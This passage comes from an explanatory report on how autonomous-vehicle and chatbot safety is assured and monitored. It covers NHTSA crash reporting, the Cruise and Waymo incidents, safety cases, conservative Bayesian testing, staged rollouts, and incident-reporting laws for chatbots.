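The reports don't include mileage or fleet size, so crash rates can't be calculated from them alone. Even with Waymo's mileage, Teoh and colleagues had to read the crash descriptions to decide which incidents were serious enough to compare with police-reported crashes. Only 22% of the incidents definitely or possibly qualified. The researchers call this manual review unsustainable as fleets grow.

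The order also covers driver assistance systems. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it may look more dangerous because it monitors better. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 changes for no longer requiring reports of assistance-system crashes in which the car needed towing but nobody went to hospital, no airbag deployed and no pedestrian was hit.

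### Cruise in October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. She survived with serious injuries.

At the time, the order required a first report within one day and a second within ten days. Products Liability Law Reporter notes that neither report mentioned the dragging, which Cruise disclosed to NHTSA the following month. CleanTechnica adds that the video Cruise gave California regulators ended when the car first stopped.

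California took away Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise paid $1.5 million and amended four crash reports.

The system worked in that a dangerous fault took the whole fleet off the road within weeks. But the regulators depended on Cruise to describe the crash, and its account left out the most important part for safety, which was that the car drove on with a person underneath. The car may have had no time to stop before hitting someone thrown in front of it, but driving on afterwards was a fault engineers could fix.

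### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 17 and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. In December it formally recalled 3,067 cars. A software recall records the defect and the update without requiring the cars to go to a garage.

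The update didn't end the problem. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, says that five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

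In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices it.

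Crash reporting would not have revealed this fault, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that film passing vehicles. Austin and Atlanta account for only 11% of Waymo's driverless miles, and the recorded violations may reflect where people were looking as much as where the cars behaved worst. The January incident also involved a human mistake, so a simulation of the driving software alone would have missed it.

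### The argument behind a release

A safety case sets out why a company believes its system is safe enough. The British military standard, which Habli and colleagues quote, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and railway industries adopted them after their own disasters.

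The main standard for automated vehicles is UL 4600, first published in 2020. It requires the developer to make safety claims, support each with evidence, and address each hazard on a long list or explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't prescribe a road test or a maximum crash rate. An independent assessor checks the result. After release, the developer tracks indicators that would show whether a claim has stopped being true.

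In the case of the school buses, a developer might claim that its cars stay stopped until the bus withdraws its stop arm. It would support this with claims that the software recognises the signals and asks for help when unsure, and that remote assistants answer correctly. One wrong answer doesn't disprove the last claim, but it should prompt the developer to measure how often assistants are wrong. A suitable indicator would be the share of encounters in which a car moves too early.

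Waymo published its own framework in 2023. It divides hazards into those from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service, such as remote assistance or a passenger who leaves a door open. The scenario tests and simulated deployments described earlier provide part of the evidence. Waymo did not publish the full safety case, so outsiders can judge what kinds of evidence it collects but not whether that evidence is sufficient.

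A review after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that safety cases could become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues, who support the approach, concede that industries adopt it because it seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's recall had failed to fully address the problem.

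### The United Nations scheme

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) lists the five kinds of evidence that the UN scheme combines: simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring after release. Simulation covers many scenarios cheaply, and the physical tests check the simulator. The audit examines the manufacturer's methods and how it manages safety. Monitoring looks for behaviour that differs from what the approved system should do, including after software updates.

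The resulting rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They require, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they set no numerical limits. Op den Camp and de Gelder write that the work of translating "competent and careful" driving into numbers is unfinished. Two countries could therefore examine the same evidence and reach different decisions.

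The forum adopted two texts in June 2026 because its members belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each country must put into its own law. Sidley, an American law firm, says the United States "almost certainly will not" do so. The other, provisionally numbered 185, is a UN Regulation for countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale. The depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object, so this regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take about a month to enter into force.

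### Combining earlier confidence with clean miles

A company that has done all this work before release has some reason to trust its car. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference that takes account of that trust without exaggerating it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the engineers begin with a confidence $\theta$ that the car's death rate per mile is at most some ambitious target $\epsilon$. Many prior distributions for the death rate fit that statement. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, the engineers would have to choose one, but the conservative method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion about the car's safety.

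If nobody dies during the test, the least favourable belief puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest on a rate just above the limit $p$ that the car has to meet. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the limit is then

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

In this example, the highest acceptable death rate is that of human drivers, and the target is a rate 100 times lower. Someone who is initially 90% confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, or 476 million miles if their initial confidence is 10%. RAND's calculation, which ignores prior evidence, gives 275 million miles.

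By the same theorem, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, given the paper's assumption that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Under that assumption, the least favourable belief treats a good car as almost perfect, so one death is strong evidence that the car is bad. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the car is safer than the original target.

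The method also needs a good reason for the 90%. The researchers suggest a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it in ways that don't work for a neural network. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends the method to new software versions and new environments, where engineers also have to state how the old and new failure rates are likely related.

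Suppose a chatbot's limit is one serious failure in a million conversations and its target is 100 times lower. Starting with 90% confidence that it meets the target would reduce the required number of clean conversations from 3 million to about 755,000, while starting with 10% would raise it to 5.2 million. A pharmacy chatbot that checks every answer against a list of drug interactions might justify high initial confidence on that one hazard. It is hard to see what would justify it for a general chatbot across all its users. Repeated conversations with the same user are another problem because they aren't independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to such cases and finds that failures in a row require more additional testing than the same number spread out.

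### Gradual rollouts and live monitoring

Chatbot developers often give a new model to a small share of users first, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone recognises a fault.

Suppose a faulty version fails once in 10,000 conversations, and the service has 500 million conversations a week. If one failure in 100 leads to a complaint and the company reacts after ten complaints, it reacts after about 1,000 failures. Those 1,000 failures take around three hours at full release and two weeks with 1% of users. If the company then needs a day to withdraw the model, users experience another 7,100 failures at full release but only 71 in the small rollout. A small first stage therefore mainly limits the harm done while people are still working out what is wrong.

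When harm develops slowly, that period can be long. The man who quits his lithium may relapse long after a two-week trial has ended.

Chatbot developers have some advantages over car companies. They can keep the full text of a conversation, so an investigator can read what the model received and answered, then try the same input on a repaired version. They can use automated classifiers to check live conversations for signs of danger. They can also replace the model for everyone within about a day, although they can't recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

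Chatbot companies lack the outside records that a car crash leaves, such as police reports and insurance claims. They also publish no common measure of exposure. Weekly user numbers don't show how many conversations were about medicines or involved people at risk.

Safety cases for chatbots are less developed than those for cars. According to Habli and colleagues, work on frontier models has focused almost entirely on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They propose adding arguments about the product, its surroundings and the ethical trade-offs. For the woman on warfarin, a safety case would have to claim that the product stores the medicines users mention, that the model uses those notes, and that it asks about medicines when it has no notes. Tests with simulated users could support the first two claims fairly well. The third also depends on whether real people answer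 the question.

### Which chatbot incidents companies must report

In December 2026, European and Californian law require some reports, but neither has a close equivalent of the Standing General Order.

| Rule | What companies report | Status in December 2026 | Harm to one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general models | Applies | Covered if it is death or serious harm to health |
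| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Doesn't apply yet | Covered, but few general chatbots count as high-risk |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | Applies | Mostly not covered |
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals by companion chatbots | Safety duties apply, reports start in July 2027 | Counts referrals, not harm |

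Article 55 comes closest to covering the woman on warfarin. Under the Act, a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system directly or indirectly causes. Developers must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice allows ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm. But the developer first has to learn that she was in hospital and accept that the chatbot contributed. The Act also doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports, so outside researchers can't use them as they use NHTSA's.

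Senate Bill 53 has a different purpose. It covers incidents such as deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Bad advice about a painkiller doesn't qualify, and neither would a thousand separate relapses caused by the same faulty update.

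Senate Bill 243 does concern individual users. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service, and injured users can sue. But a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that the chatbot has become better at noticing them, or that it now gives everyone a crisis number. Nobody can tell which without knowing in how many conversations a referral was needed. NHTSA's crash reports also lack a denominator.

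A closer equivalent would require companies to report every known death, suicide attempt and emergency admission that followed a relevant conversation, whether or not the company accepts responsibility. Companies would also have to report the software version involved and the total number of conversations of that kind. The companies that monitor most carefully would probably report the most incidents, so regulators would also have to check how thoroughly each company monitors.

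### Privacy

Monitoring conversations is more intrusive than recording traffic. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, sometimes because they don't want another person to know. Monitoring can also reduce safety if it makes users less open. In the earlier example, 30% of kidney patients mention their disease, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 5% of those who don't. If fear of being monitored reduced the 30% to 20%, the share of all kidney patients who get a harmful answer would rise from 3.5% to 4%.

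Companies can reduce the intrusion by having software check conversations first and staff read only the ones it flags. But when harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so staff would mostly read the conversations of people who aren't in danger.

NHTSA's practice is a useful model for public reports. The agency gives the month of a crash but not the day, withholds the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number, and removes personal information. A similar chatbot record could give the kind of harm, the software version and the relevant facts about the user, but leave out the transcript. Even this record could identify someone if the facts are unusual enough, and testers often need the unusual cases most.

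### Experiments on the public

Critics object that staged release is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. The objection is strongest for bystanders, such as children getting off a school bus, because unlike passengers they didn't choose the robotaxi. Waymo kept driving near schools in Austin after the authorities there had asked it to stop. Chatbot users have accepted terms of service, but they may not know they are trying a new version, and their families haven't agreed to any terms.

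One reply is that delay also does harm if the system is safer than what people would otherwise use. Waymo's crash record supports this argument for cars. The argument is weaker for chatbots because no comparable record shows that users are better off with them than with the alternatives. It also justifies releasing a good system, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place while the rest of the service performs well.

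Another reply is that some evidence can only come from real use, since simulated users can't be harmed and test tracks have no real schoolchildren. That supports a small, well-monitored trial more than a quick expansion. The developer should also decide beforehand what result would stop the trial. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but no agreed rule required the company to delay the release because of them.

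If a developer kept users with signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts out of the first stage, they would be safer during the trial, but the developer would learn nothing from it about how the new model affects them before the full release. Medicine has the same problem with pregnant women, whom drug trials have often excluded. It might be better to keep vulnerable users on the old model at first, then give the new one to a small number who have agreed to take part, with a clinician following them, before releasing it to the rest.
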